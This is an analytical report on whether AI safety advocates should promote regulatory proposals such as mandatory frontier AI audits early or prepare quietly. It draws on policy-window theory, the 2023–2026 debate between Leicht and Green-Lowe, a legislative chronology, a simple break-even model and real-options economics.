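# Costs and risks of promoting AI safety proposals before their moment

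## What it means to promote a proposal too early

Early promotion of a proposal to regulate advanced artificial intelligence means campaigning for it openly, or introducing it as a bill, before politicians are in a position to pass it. The alternative is quiet preparation, in which advocates draft the proposal, test it within a small group, and delay the public campaign until politicians can pass it. Campaigning too early can discredit the idea, fix a poor version of it in law, rouse opponents, or use up money and goodwill. But if advocates wait too long, politicians who suddenly want a law may have only someone else's draft to pass, or none at all.

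Take mandatory outside audits of AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as an independent check, using non-public information, of the safety and security claims made by developers of the most capable ("frontier") systems. It ranks audits on four levels of assurance, the lowest of which matches the best current practice. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Someone who read this in January 2026 and wanted a law could have started campaigning immediately with a half-finished design, or waited and kept working on the design.

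Lawmakers acted before the design of AI audits was settled. On 6 July 2026, Illinois enacted the first annual audit requirement in the United States, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, had objected in committee that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" with no national standards to guide them. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that on 23 July two members of Congress proposed a federal bill that included independent audits. OpenAI had endorsed the bill by September, according to the headline of CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Anyone who had waited for the upper levels of assurance to become feasible would have missed these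 developments. It is harder to say whether the campaigners were right not to wait, since the Illinois audits do not begin until 2028.

### Streams and policy windows

The usual account of why timing matters comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who studied the US federal government in the 1970s and published his findings in 1984. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains that Kingdon treated noticing a problem, developing solutions and choosing one as three "streams" that run separately and can occur in any order, rather than as steps officials take in sequence.

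In the problem stream, officials face many conditions and can take only a few of them seriously. An accident or other "focusing event" may draw their attention to one, mostly when it confirms an existing worry. In the policy stream, researchers, congressional staff, civil servants and interest groups pass proposals around and revise them, often before anyone in power has asked for a solution. Kingdon called this slow work "softening up". The proposals change, and specialists and officials get used to them. The proposals that survive tend to be workable, affordable, compatible with the specialists' values, and tolerable to the public and to elected politicians. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government, pressure from organised interests and what politicians take to be the national mood. It determines whether the people with power have a motive to act.

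A policy window is the short period when attention, a workable proposal and political will coincide, so that a law can pass. Most windows close before anyone uses them. A policy entrepreneur is a legislator, lobbyist, academic or campaigner who puts time and reputation into a favoured solution and, when a window opens, presents it as the answer to a problem.

Elizabeth Warren's campaign for a consumer finance agency went through all of these steps. In 2007 Warren, then a law professor, shared a working paper with a research group at the Tobin Project, which brings academics together on policy questions. She then published *Unsafe at Any Rate*, which pointed out that Americans could not buy a toaster with a one-in-five chance of bursting into flames, but could legally be sold a mortgage with the same chance of losing a family its home. The article proposed a commission to police financial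 products. The policy stream now had a proposal. The financial crisis then supplied the problem, and the 2008 elections supplied the politics, as Democrats won the presidency and enlarged their existing majorities in both chambers of Congress. Congress took up the idea in 2009 and included it in the Dodd-Frank financial reform the following year. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau a Democracy Idea Opens Today* (Anbinder, 2011) noted that the agency opened four years after the article. This one success doesn't show how many other articles from 2007 led nowhere.

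*Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) quotes Kingdon's conclusion that once a policy window opens, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". This is a reason to start work on a proposal early, but not necessarily to promote it early. Kingdon's list of what entrepreneurs do in advance ranges from lunches and circulated papers to testimony and draft bills. Some of this work is quiet and some is very public, and his framework does not establish which is better.

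The idea of a policy window has other limits. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé 2026) reviews work that splits the window in two: an agenda window, in which a problem and a solution come together as a proposal, and a decision window, in which politicians bargain over adopting it. Proposals for outside audits got through both windows in Illinois, but had got through only the agenda window in Congress by the end of November 2026. Signé also cites evidence that a focusing event does not open a window by itself; much depends on whether organised groups are ready to use the event. The idea can also become circular. If an analyst calls a moment a window because a law passed then, the label does not explain why the law passed.

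Windows are only partly a matter of luck, however. Cairney cites a quantitative study of Canada in which the most frequent source of windows was elections, which come on known dates. He also reports that entrepreneurs tend to have more influence in smaller systems, where one person can work on the problem, the solution and the politics at once. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the Illinois bill, worked at the state level, where this is easier than in Washington.

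### The Overton window

The Overton window is the range of policies that politicians can support without undue risk to their re-election, not a period of time like a policy window. Joseph Overton developed the idea in the mid-1990s at the Mackinac Center, a think tank in Michigan. The window usually moves slowly, as public norms change. The Mackinac Center's *What Is the Overton Window* gives the example of drunk driving. Campaigners needed decades to secure tough penalties, and today a politician who proposed weakening them would be very unpopular.

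A proposal can be inside the Overton window when no policy window is open. *Enacting Forward-Looking Policy in a Democracy* (Fehsenfeld, 2021) describes the attempt to cap US greenhouse gas emissions in 2009 and 2010. Large majorities of voters told pollsters they favoured action on climate change but ranked it near the bottom of their concerns. The bill passed the House narrowly, and party leaders never brought it to a vote in the Senate. The reverse can also happen. An AI disaster might open a policy window even though few politicians would yet defend a state takeover of the laboratories.

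Rebecca Brown, writing on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, reports that Overton saw little point in advocating policies the public finds unacceptable, and thought that think tanks should first shift the debate until such policies become respectable. Before anyone drafted a bill on audits, then, advocates would spend years arguing that companies should not check their own work. Scholars who have extended Kingdon's framework describe a role advocates could play in the meantime, the "problem broker", who publicises a problem without promoting a particular solution.

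### Three meanings of "early"

A critic who calls a proposal premature may mean that the danger is not yet visible, that nobody understands the technology well enough to write a good rule, or that politicians are unwilling to act. These complaints correspond roughly to Kingdon's problem, policy and politics streams. A proposal can be early in one sense and late in another.

The Illinois law is a good example of how a proposal can be too early in one sense but not in another. Its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, argued that the harms were no longer theoretical, citing a mass shooting that he called AI-inspired and an attack on a water utility. By that reasoning the law was, if anything, late. TechNet complained about missing standards, meaning that the law came too early for the technology. Brundage and colleagues lend that some support, observing that existing rules contain few substantive standards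 for an auditor to apply and mostly just require companies to have a safety policy of some kind. Politically, the timing was excellent, as the bill passed the Illinois House unanimously and lost only five votes in the Senate. In Congress, the same idea still lacked majority support in late November, when Jonathan Tam's summary in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* listed independent audits among proposals that had yet to become law. Much of the argument about timing goes wrong because sponsors respond to "too early" with a list of harms when the objection was about missing standards.

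### Four costs of going early

Discredit is the loss of trust in an idea, or in its advocates, that results from promoting it before there is enough evidence. Suppose campaigners in 2023 had demanded audits on the ground that an unaudited model would cause a catastrophe within two years. If no catastrophe had happened by 2025, the case for audits would have been no weaker on its merits, but officials who remembered the forecast would have had a reason to discount the next one. A proposal can also be defeated without being discredited. For example, a bill can die because the session ended and come back a year later with its reputation intact.

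Lock-in occurs when a rule persists after experience has shown it to be poorly designed, because it is hard to change. This might happen with the Illinois audits. Wisor complained that the auditor will check only whether a developer follows its own safety framework, so a company could comply with a weak framework and still release something dangerous. The law also covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* notes that such a threshold may capture more companies as computing gets cheaper. Firms that sell audits, and developers that have already paid to comply, would have reasons to defend the original version. A September 2026 paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology warned of "regulatory moats", rules that shelter established firms from newcomers, according to Broadband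 Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Flawed laws can sometimes be changed, however. Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 with admitted flaws and amended it several times over fifty years with support from both parties. Fehsenfeld suggests that enacting a law first and fixing it later may be rational when opportunities to legislate are so rare. This approach depends on both parties staying committed to the law.

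The word "backlash" is more useful if it means only opposition that a proposal itself provokes, and that would otherwise have been weaker or absent, rather than any opposition. TechNet's objection does not appear to meet this definition, since an industry group might have objected to audits in any year. A single clause can also be what provokes the opposition. A federal bill of 4 June 2026 combined twice-yearly audits of the leading laboratories with a three-year freeze on state AI laws, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Since the freeze may have caused the rejection, it would be rash to count it as a backlash against audits. SB 1047, the California AI safety bill vetoed in 2024, raises the same difficulty on a larger scale.

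Wasted effort is the money, staff time and political favours that go into a campaign without producing a lasting law, as happened with the emissions bill. Fehsenfeld also counts effort spent on laws that the next government reverses, and cites Dodd-Frank, which passed the Senate with only three Republican votes and which the Trump administration later weakened. Anything that survives a defeat, such as a tested text, some allies or a few legislators who have got used to the idea, reduces the waste. What the same people could have won elsewhere adds to it. In Fehsenfeld's view, conditions in 2009 were wrong for a cap on emissions but right for a modest increase in energy research budgets.

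### Quiet preparation and its costs

Quiet preparation avoids some of these problems by keeping the campaign out of public view, even if the idea is public. Few efforts are entirely quiet, however. Warren, for example, tried her proposal on a small group and then published it before there was any prospect of a law. *Frontier AI Auditing* was a public document with more than forty authors, but it left open which standards a legal mandate should hold companies to.

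The most obvious cost of drafting a proposal among a few allies is that the design goes untested. Softening up improves a proposal because people who dislike it find faults that a circle of friends may miss. Audits also need practical trials. Brundage and colleagues call for pilot audits inside companies and an accreditation scheme for auditors, and a handful of drafters can't produce either alone.

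A small group that works quietly may also have a well-written proposal but no supporters when the policy window opens. In Fehsenfeld's four case studies of Congress, attempts at forward-looking laws failed or shrank to small steps when politically important parts of the public were not mobilised. Four cases are a small sample, but the emissions bill fits the pattern well. Studies showed that it was technically feasible, but too few voters cared enough about it.

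Developing a proposal in private also creates suspicion if outsiders find out. Signé notes that entrepreneurs sometimes develop proposals in small, closed networks to keep opponents out, and opponents who discover this have a grievance unrelated to the proposal's merits. Audit proposals are open to this suspicion. Drafters need to know how laboratories work, so they will probably consult them, and a rule that companies helped to write in private is easy to portray as a rule written for them.

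### Chronology, November 2022 to December 2026

For the later entries, the dates of the state laws come from National Law Review, those of the June 2026 order and the American AI Security Act from MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, and that of the midterm elections from *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Sources differ on when the FRONTIER Act, the federal audit bill, was introduced. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) gives June, while Ripon Advance, writing four days after the event, gives 23 July.

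| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 22 March 2023 | Open letter calls for a six-month pause in training the largest models |
| 30 May 2023 | Researchers and executives sign a one-sentence statement on extinction risk |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |
| 7 February 2024 | Senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California |
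| May 2024 | Colorado enacts its AI Act |
| 1 August 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force |
| 29 September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes the Biden order |
| 1 July 2025 | US Senate strikes a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 |
| December 2025 | New York enacts the RAISE Act |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs an order on advanced AI security, with voluntary testing |
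| 4 June 2026 | Great American AI Act: federal audits and a freeze on state laws |
| 6 July 2026 | Illinois enacts SB 315, with annual audits from 2028 |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) |
| September 2026 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act; White House Accord on Super Intelligence |
| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win both chambers of Congress |
| 10 November 2026 | American AI Security Act, with mandatory government reviews |
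| 1 December 2026 | FRONTIER Act still under revision |

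## Arguments for waiting and for speaking early

People who worry about advanced AI have argued for roughly a decade about when to promote their proposals, mostly in essays and on internet forums. Those who wanted more campaigning usually ran campaign groups, while the more cautious tended to work for research institutes, think tanks or grant-makers, which need officials to take them seriously. Many had met with policymakers, but they reported their impressions more often than measurements.

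### Reticence before 2022

Before ChatGPT, one reason to avoid talking to governments about AI was that officials who learned it was dangerous would also learn it was powerful, and might decide to fund more of it. Jason Green-Lowe, who later ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small advocacy group in Washington, recalled people saying that governments might want to nationalise AI if they knew how powerful it would become. The worry has made some people careful even when talking among themselves. One forum contributor who wrote about AI arms races consulted two people privately before posting, and remained unsure whether it would do harm if governments heard the idea.

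Another reason to wait was that nobody knew what to ask for. In 2017 Carrick Flynn, whom Brookings lists as the founding assistant director of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, published *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*. Flynn thought that tangled, poorly defined questions were holding the field back. He wanted people to do "disentanglement" research, which turns a vague worry into questions that others can work on. One reader summarized his advice as three options: do this research, help run an institute that does it, or get into a position of influence and wait for the goals to become clear. The summary ended by telling people to apply to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, so the advice also served as recruitment. The essay is now labeled "No longer endorsed".

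*Long term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, a careers guide, advised newcomers to spend their first few years learning how government works "rather than pushing for a specific proposal". It mentioned the unilateralist's curse: if ten people can each publicise an idea and nine think it harmful, the tenth may still publicise it. Funders were also hesitant. According to Green-Lowe, Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy was still unsure in 2021 whether speeding up AI would be good or bad, but by 2023 he tentatively supported some policies.

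When public attention arrived, people in the field asked why they had so little to offer. In the forum thread *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, one contributor said they had seen the change coming and had given up much technical work in 2022 to do outreach. In the same comment, the contributor asked for donations to the Center for AI Safety. Others had resisted switching to outreach because they thought it backfires when done badly and that the field would do it badly.

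### Leicht's case against the early campaigns

Anton Leicht's *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) is the most systematic argument that AI safety advocates moved too soon. Leicht was a doctoral researcher who also worked for KIRA, an AI policy think tank. He had no bill to defend, though the course he recommended suits think tanks better than protest groups. By December 2024, Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, the Biden executive order was in danger, and the EU AI Act was unpopular in the member states that mattered most to AI. Leicht doubted that two years of campaigning had made a comprehensive safety law by 2028 much more likely. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the campaigns, so his case depends on how plausible its premises are.

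Leicht first discussed vivid warnings that fail to come true. Restrictive rules need a frightening justification. Policy organisations usually hedge their claims, but the hedges get lost in short meetings and press reports. Advocates often talked about AI-assisted pathogens, for example, because politicians could picture them. Some decision-makers came away thinking the danger was more urgent than the evidence justified. When later evidence suggested that the models of the time posed limited biological risks, the advocates lost credibility. Leicht did not say how many officials reacted this way.

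A note of caution on the Effective Altruism Forum raised a similar fear in 2023. Its author expected dangerous AI in perhaps 15 to 40 years and worried that the campaign had been "too successful too soon". By 2028, the author thought, AI might have caused no catastrophe and brought only useful products and the everyday harms that AI ethics researchers had predicted. People would then remember the extinction warnings as they remember *The Limits to Growth*, the gloomy 1972 report on resources and population, and would stop listening just as the risk became acute. The author did not call the warnings a mistake, and mainly advised campaigners to admit that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive.

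Commenters disagreed about whether anyone would feel misled. One expected AI to be so impressive by 2033 that the old warnings would look more reasonable, and the author accepted this as a strong counter-argument. Another thought that people who enjoyed impressive AI products would instead conclude that the pessimists had tried to delay something harmless. A quiet 2028 looked less likely by the summer of 2026, when the sponsor of the Illinois audit law could cite harms that he said had already happened.

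Leicht also argued that rules for future technology bring burdens early and benefits late. Companies have to file reports at once, and critics can immediately complain about bureaucracy, but nobody benefits in 2025 from a law that prevents a disaster in 2030. This supports delay only if the benefits become easier to see later. Any law that prevents rare disasters has this problem to some extent.

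Leicht also complained about safety advocates' allies. European advocates wanted the AI Act to cover general-purpose models, and to save the bill at the last minute they sided with a broad civil society coalition that industry and right-wing parties disliked. In California, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, which let opponents portray the bill as an attempt to slow AI for the union's benefit. When advocates agreed with the leading developers about testing, critics made the opposite accusation of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Leicht admitted that the California case was less clear-cut, since SB 1047 had sincere supporters across the political spectrum.

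Leicht returned to the subject after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, where Vice President Vance rejected "safety" as the theme. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, he wrote that Republicans associated AI safety with Democrats closely enough to retaliate against it, while Democrats did not care enough about it to enact safety policy when they won. Polls showed that voters approved of safety rules but ranked the subject far below their main concerns.

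Opponents also stay organised after they win. Many critics of SB 1047, including smaller companies and academics who favour open-source software, kept opposing it even after its supporters made substantial concessions. Leicht expected them to be more effective next time because they already knew each other and knew which attacks worked. Illinois is a partial counterexample, since the audit bill passed easily there despite TechNet's objections. But Illinois is only one state, and the leading AI laboratories are not based there.

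Leicht would have used the first policy window to build up AI safety institutes rather than to seek binding rules. These government bodies test models and employ technical staff. They had attracted little organised opposition when they were founded, and their advice would carry weight when the next window opened. He acknowledged that the American institute was vulnerable because it was connected with more contentious policy. In 2025 the British and American governments both removed "safety" from their institutes' names, but the institutes survived.

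Leicht stated that his argument assumes the risks will grow fairly smoothly, so that moderate harms come before catastrophic ones and give politicians a reason to act. He noted that some serious scholars reject this assumption and that his argument is weaker if they are right. His verdict also depended on the campaigners' goals. If they believed 2023 was their only chance, they had not "jumped the gun" and should perhaps have pushed harder, but if they wanted a strong position in later debates, they might well have gone too early.

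### Other ways a campaign could backfire

Trevor Levin, who worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, questioned the common defence that radical proposals shift the Overton window and make moderate ones look reasonable. He thought the metaphor misleads people because nobody closes a real window by accident while trying to open it, so they easily forget that an extreme demand can make its supporters and their milder ideas look foolish. Policymakers have little time and often judge a proposal by whether credible people agree on it. In Levin's experience, effective groups in Washington looked for small wins that were worth having and reduced what they would need to ask for later.

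Levin said he knew of little systematic evidence on either side. Someone replied by citing research on anchoring, in which an extreme first number pulls later estimates towards it, and experiments on radical flanks, which had mixed results. They also noted that people may hide an opinion until someone else voices it. Anchoring is well established, but its effect on price estimates may not extend to a staffer's opinion of a lobbyist.

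*AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, a 2023 essay, by contrast attributes the risk of backfire less to speaking early than to speaking evasively. If campaigners who fear human extinction talk to lawmakers only about bioweapons and "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards, lawmakers could pass rules on both and companies could find ways to comply, while the training of ever more capable systems continued. The campaigners would then have to explain that they had another reason all along. Lawmakers who thought they were postponing the economic benefits of AI only until companies fixed the jailbreaks would have grounds to feel tricked.

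The author also warned campaigners not to make claims outside their expertise. One group's website predicted that criminals would probably use AI to hack everything and shut down the internet, which the author expected any security expert to dismiss. The author persuaded the group to make changes. The author recommended telling politicians plainly about extinction, and so supported speaking early about the danger but was wary of asking early for the wrong rule. The author has since partly changed their mind.

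A commenter on *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* defended imperfect rules with a calculation using illustrative numbers. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI develops slowly enough for society to react. A strategy with a 50% chance of working in that case, and no chance otherwise, succeeds 40% of the time. It beats a strategy with a 5% chance of working either way unless the chance of slow development falls below 10%. On these figures, someone would have to strongly doubt Leicht's assumption of smooth progress to prefer the second strategy.

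The old fear of attracting investment also persisted. One writer who favoured a pause, and who expected AI to kill everyone within the decade, still thought campaigning for one was about as likely to do harm as good, because it would convince some governments that AI was dangerous but others that it was powerful and that they should build it first.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggested that one attack might have been a foreseeable result of experts sounding the alarm too early. The attack was linked to a man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public Discord server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. PauseAI condemned the attack. One person's actions are weak evidence about timing, since a later alarm might have reached him too.

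### Replies from the advocates

Green-Lowe gave the most detailed reply in a series of posts in 2025. He had an interest in the outcome, as he was asking donors to double or triple the budgets of advocacy groups, including his own. He estimated that US AI governance had more than three researchers for every advocate, so many proposals became "orphaned", meaning that nobody took them to a person who could adopt them after they were published. He listed eleven, including a 2020 proposal that AI companies promise to share any enormous profits. Five years later, he knew of nobody who had written the clause.

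Writing a bill also taught CAIP things it would not have found in the academic literature. People kept asking which government department would run the office its model bill proposed. CAIP talked to staff at NIST, the federal standards agency, learned that NIST did not want to enforce anything, and decided that the Commerce Department would need a new office. However, advocates who preferred quiet preparation could have had the same conversations without a public campaign. One commenter defended the backlog of orphaned proposals, arguing that some promising policies turn out to be harmful or impractical, so it is sensible to draft only a fraction of them.

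Green-Lowe replied to Leicht that a bill will meet opposition whenever it is introduced. In 2024 Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists, most of whom would have had jobs without any campaign for AI safety. Bills take months to pass, so these lobbyists would have time to organise against one in any year. An early bill makes the opposition appear sooner, so the bill seems to have created it. Green-Lowe was claiming, in effect, that very little of the opposition is backlash in the narrow sense. That seems more convincing for large companies with permanent lobbyists than for academics and small firms, who might never have organised without a bill like SB 1047 to fight.

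He thought silence would damage credibility too. People would wonder whether experts meant it if they warned of catastrophe for years but never proposed a law, and would ask why if experts kept the danger to themselves until someone died. He also believed that advocates learn by practising and cannot build relationships with politicians in the week a crisis begins.

Legislation also takes time. Green-Lowe estimated that a bill introduced in May 2025 with massive support might lead to working regulations by October 2027, after Congress had passed it and an agency had hired staff and written the rules. Advocates did not have that support, and he thought building it could take three years, which would push the date to 2030.

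He also compared the costs and benefits in dollars. CAIP's proposals would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry about $1 billion. If a life is worth $1 million, a 0.1% chance of saving a billion people is worth $1 trillion. The multiplication is correct, but it leaves out Leicht's worry that an early campaign could reduce the chance of preventing the same catastrophe with a later law. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points would cancel the benefit.

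The two men largely agreed about partisanship. Green-Lowe said it was careless to have pushed for the Biden order, which only one party supported, and he wanted every bill to have sponsors from both parties.

Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, criticised the hope that a warning shot would persuade people. She imagined an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. At first, separate hospitals report the deaths and attribute them to a power cut or a faulty update. Lawyers offer explanations that protect their clients, and by the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest. For an event to work as a warning, people must already believe that such an event would mean danger, recognise it quickly when it happens, and know what to do next.

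Elmore gave her own reaction to ChatGPT as an example. She had thought for years about what it would mean if a computer could hold a conversation, so when one did, she left her job in another field and started PauseAI US within months. She concluded that how much advocates gain from a warning shot depends on how much they have done to prepare people for it, and she thought PauseAI's message was good preparation. *Explaining the Joke*, which also supports a pause, similarly argues that in American politics, where the parties tend to divide over every issue, the reaction to an accident will depend on which stories and policies are already in circulation.

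Some readers agreed with much of Elmore's post but objected to its framing or to the strategy it implied. One accepted that the groundwork was necessary but said that people who expect sudden windows of opportunity should still plan differently from those who expect opinion to change gradually. On that view, some people could prepare quietly as long as others were explaining the danger to the public in the meantime.

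In mid-2026 the head of CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs governments, argued that AI safety now lacked political will more than ideas. He warned readers to discount his view because his organisation did this kind of work. Only 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, though that number had been doubling about every five and a half months. Of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, fewer than 1% explicitly discussed risks to human existence, though a reader who checked them found that about 7% raised some form of loss of control.

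He blamed advocates for part of this. About ten organisations, most of which had signed a public call for "red lines" on AI, sent a joint submission to an international consultation that named no risks. They feared that officials who disagreed about one danger would ignore the whole document. CeSIA refused to sign and sent its own submission. Gabriel Alfour (2026) made much the same complaint in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*. Alfour, who devised a programme at the campaign group ControlAI for briefing institutions on extinction risk, thought that think tanks worried too much about respectability and the Overton window when most policymakers had never heard of the danger.

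The CeSIA argument matters for timing because persuasion is slow. In one study, ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, so a single meeting with a minister's adviser will probably change very little. Advocates would have to start long before a policy window opened and keep repeating themselves. When Anthropic's Mythos model drew governments' attention to AI hacking in 2026, officials who met CeSIA took some interest in cyber-security but went no further, and some still asked, "isn't it just hype?"

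CeSIA's head also addressed the fear of locking in a bad law, arguing that if the chance of AI taking over is about 50%, doing nothing is much more dangerous than passing a poor rule. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worries more about bad laws, puts the chance much lower. They disagree mostly about how dangerous AI is, and better evidence about policy windows would not settle that.

Leicht did not recommend waiting for a disaster. He pointed out that AI might go well until it went very badly, and that nobody knew how much of normal politics would survive the first serious accident. He still advised against quick wins that would make new enemies, such as another fight like the one over SB 1047 or an alliance with environmentalists against data centres. In July 2025 he added that ideas stay infeasible if nobody develops them. Advocates who hold back would therefore have to spend the time turning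 their proposals into something a government could use.

### Where the two sides disagree about the facts

The two sides disagree about whether proposals create opponents or merely reveal them. If Green-Lowe is right, postponing SB 1047 would only have postponed the fight. If Leicht is right, the bill united people who would otherwise have stayed apart, and later bills should face better-organised opposition. The two sides also make different assumptions about how long officials remember a failed warning. The 2023 note of caution matters a great deal if officials hold such a warning against everyone in the field for years, and much less if they forget it after the next election.

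They also differ on whether smaller harms will come before a catastrophe, and on whether politicians would understand those harms without years of prior explanation. Leicht's argument depends on the smaller harms coming first, while Elmore doubts that they would help much by themselves. The case for waiting also depends on how long it takes to make a proposal workable and get officials used to it. If it takes a few months, advocates can wait for an opening, but if it takes three years or more, as Green-Lowe assumed, those who wait for a crisis before they start will probably be too late.

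## A simple model of when to go public

Leicht and Green-Lowe disagree partly about probabilities, and a little algebra shows which probabilities matter most. The model below is original to this report, and its numbers are made up for illustration. It covers one proposal and one policy window. Advocates can either campaign now or prepare quietly and wait for the window, and they want to give the proposal the best chance of becoming law.

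An idea promoted early has a fairly good chance of being adopted when the policy window opens, unless it has been discredited, in which case it has very little chance. Preparing quietly avoids that risk, but officials will be hearing about the idea for the first time when the window opens.

Let c be the chance that politicians adopt an idea that circulated earlier and kept its good name, q the chance that they adopt one that advocates held quietly, and r the chance that they adopt one that circulation discredited. Let d be the chance that an early campaign discredits the idea. The campaign then succeeds with probability

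(1 − d)c + dr

and quiet preparation succeeds with probability q. Campaigning is better if (1 − d)c + dr is greater than q, which is the same as saying that c − q is greater than d(c − r). The two choices are equally good when the risk of discredit is

d* = (c − q) / (c − r)

The numerator is what advocates gain if the idea circulates and nothing goes wrong, and the denominator is what they lose if the idea's reputation collapses.

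### Two cases

Suppose a discredited idea has a 2% chance of adoption, an idea in good standing has a 40% chance, and an idea kept quiet has a 10% chance. The break-even risk of discrediting the idea is 0.30/0.38, or about 79%, so advocates should campaign if they think the risk is lower than that. If instead an idea in good standing has a 25% chance and one kept quiet has a 15% chance, the break-even risk falls to 0.10/0.23, or about 43%. An advocate who put the risk at 60% would campaign in the first case and keep quiet in the second.

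The table gives the break-even point for other values, with r at 0.02 throughout.

| Chance for a quiet idea (q) | Break-even if c = 0.40 | Break-even if c = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.22 |

If politicians almost never adopt quiet ideas, advocates should campaign even at a very high risk of discredit, and it hardly matters whether c is 0.25 or 0.40. If quiet ideas have a reasonable chance, the answer depends on how that chance compares with c. When r is close to zero, the break-even point is roughly 1 − q/c, so halving both c and q changes it only slightly. Green-Lowe's claim that advocates cannot build relationships in the week a crisis begins implies that q is low. Research on how long ideas circulate before adoption is evidence about c and q, while experiments on radical demands and the fight over SB 1047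 are evidence about d.

Advocates also have some control over d. The writer who persuaded a campaign group to change its claims about AI hacking was trying to lower d.

### Flawed laws, costs and windows that never open

An early campaign might also succeed too soon. Let f be the chance that a window opens unexpectedly and legislators pass a half-finished version, and assume that lock-in then rules out a better one. Count a good law as 1, no law as 0 and the flawed law as v, which is negative if the law does more harm than good. The early campaign is now worth

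fv + (1 − f)[(1 − d)c + dr]

If f is 0.2 and d is 0.3, the campaign would be worth 0.29 in the first case and 0.18 in the second without the flawed law. If the flawed law is half as good as a good one, these values rise to 0.33 and 0.24. If it does half as much harm as a good law does good, they fall to 0.13 and 0.04. Quiet preparation is worth 0.10 and 0.15, so the harmful law makes it the better choice only in the second case. Someone who, like the head of CeSIA, thinks catastrophe is likely will probably give even a clumsy law a positive v.

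The window may also never open. Let w be the chance that it does. This reduces the value of both choices in the same proportion, so it doesn't move the break-even point unless one choice costs more than the other. A public campaign usually does cost more. If k is the extra cost, on the scale where a good law is worth 1, the break-even point (leaving the flawed law aside) becomes

d* = (c − q − k/w) / (c − r)

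With k at 0.03 and a window certain to open, the break-even points are 0.71 and 0.30. If the chance of a window is only 30%, they fall to 0.53 and zero. In the second case, a campaign can do no better than quiet preparation even if it carries no risk of discredit. Quiet preparation also uses resources, and in the first case it would be worth only 0.03 before accounting for them.

These quantities probably affect one another. Failed warnings reduce credibility, so d tends to be high when w is low. If Elmore is right that warning shots work only on a prepared public, campaigning raises w.

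### The value of waiting

The model doesn't include time, so it leaves out what advocates might learn while they wait. Economists study this problem under the name "real options". A firm that can postpone an investment has something like a financial option, a right, but not a duty, to buy later, and it gives up that right when it invests. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, uses the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the freedom to wait is worth $86.

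This effect can be large. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, calculated that under reasonable assumptions a firm should wait until a project's benefits are twice its costs.

A public campaign is irreversible in a similar way, since nobody can unpublish a proposal. But waiting is worthwhile only if it is still possible to act later. Pindyck points out that a firm may be unable to wait if a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm. Advocates are in much the same position if legislators are likely to pass somebody else's bill when the window opens. Advocates also have no credible right to act later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, repeats an older warning that a decision made in stages is a real option only if the decision-maker has such a right.

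The same paper adds a third choice, the pilot, in which a company spends a little to learn about its own operations and postpones the main decision. A company that only waits learns nothing about itself. Quiet preparation is closer to a pilot than to waiting only if advocates use the time to draft and test their proposals.

Delay can also do permanent harm. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, applies the theory to pollution policy. Waiting can spare companies compliance costs they could not recover if a rule proved unnecessary, but nature may not recover from the pollution released in the meantime. In his example, a policy costs $2 billion and has expected benefits of $2.5 billion, so an ordinary cost-benefit test favours adopting it at once. Yet waiting ten years to learn how costly the pollution is would be better by $87 million. If the pollutant disappears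 at 1% a year instead of 2%, however, adopting the policy now is better by $162 million.

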